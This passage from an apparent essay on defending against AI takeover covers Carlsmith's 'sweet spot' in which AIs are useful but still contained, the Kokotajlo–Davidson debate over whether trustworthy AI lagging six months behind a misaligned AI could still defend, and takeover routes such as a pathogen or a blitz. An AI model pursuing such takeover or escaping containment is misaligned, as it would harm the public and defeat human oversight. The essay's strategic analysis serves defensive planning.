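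Some existing programs are very small compared with the resources going into AI. DARPA and the British agency ARIA fund research on safer software, Sentinel Bio funds DNA security, and AI companies provide models and engineers to look for flaws. But the PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth of AI agents' work per day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would be almost $6 million per researcher.

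The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment also rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing staff moved to this work. But most such work concerns the AI and its developer, and does little to protect a hospital with old software.

Waiting for better evidence would make spending on defenses easier to justify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while acting late can leave people exposed. The dilemma is less severe for defenses that would be useful even if no AI ever attempted a takeover, such as clean air, which prevents flu, and secure software, which stops criminals.

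### Could AI build the defenses in time?

Carlsmith hopes that AIs can do much of this work while they are in the sweet spot, where they are very useful but still contained. He describes a race between a feedback loop in which AIs help build more capable AIs and one in which they help make such AIs safe. If the sweet spot is initially three doublings wide and each doubling takes four months, it lasts a year. Fourfold hardening adds two doublings, extending it to 20 months. If each doubling takes two months, the same hardening extends it from six months to ten.

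Carlsmith worries that the sweet spot might be missing or too narrow, and that people might be unable to get AIs to do the useful work even when the AIs are capable of it. He also worries that the skills needed for safety work might arrive much later than those needed to speed up AI research, or that companies might not devote enough resources to safety. Even within AI research, progress can be uneven. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

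Some people think there is very little time left. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote in November that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, would probably come in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year. But the article says that even most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme ones in a few years, not a few months.

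### Is six months behind too late?

If a trustworthy AI is going to build the defenses, how far it lags behind the most capable misaligned AI may matter. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than that.

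Davidson replied that installing equipment and an AI takeover would both take years. He therefore saw some hope even if only one company makes its AI safe, and a reason not to merge all AI projects into one.

Their disagreement depends partly on the speed of progress. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, an AI that is six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. If it doubles every two months, that rises to eight times. The disagreement also depends on the kind of attack. Davidson's reply is convincing if the misaligned AI has to build robots and factories first, since the defenders can build during those years too. It is much weaker against a pathogen or a blitz, because the defenders can use only what they have already installed.

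In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI is already better at this work, and improving faster, than he had realized. He is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Shorter timelines make his reply to Kokotajlo harder to rely on, because slow defenses such as air treatment would have to be well under way before the trustworthy AI exists.
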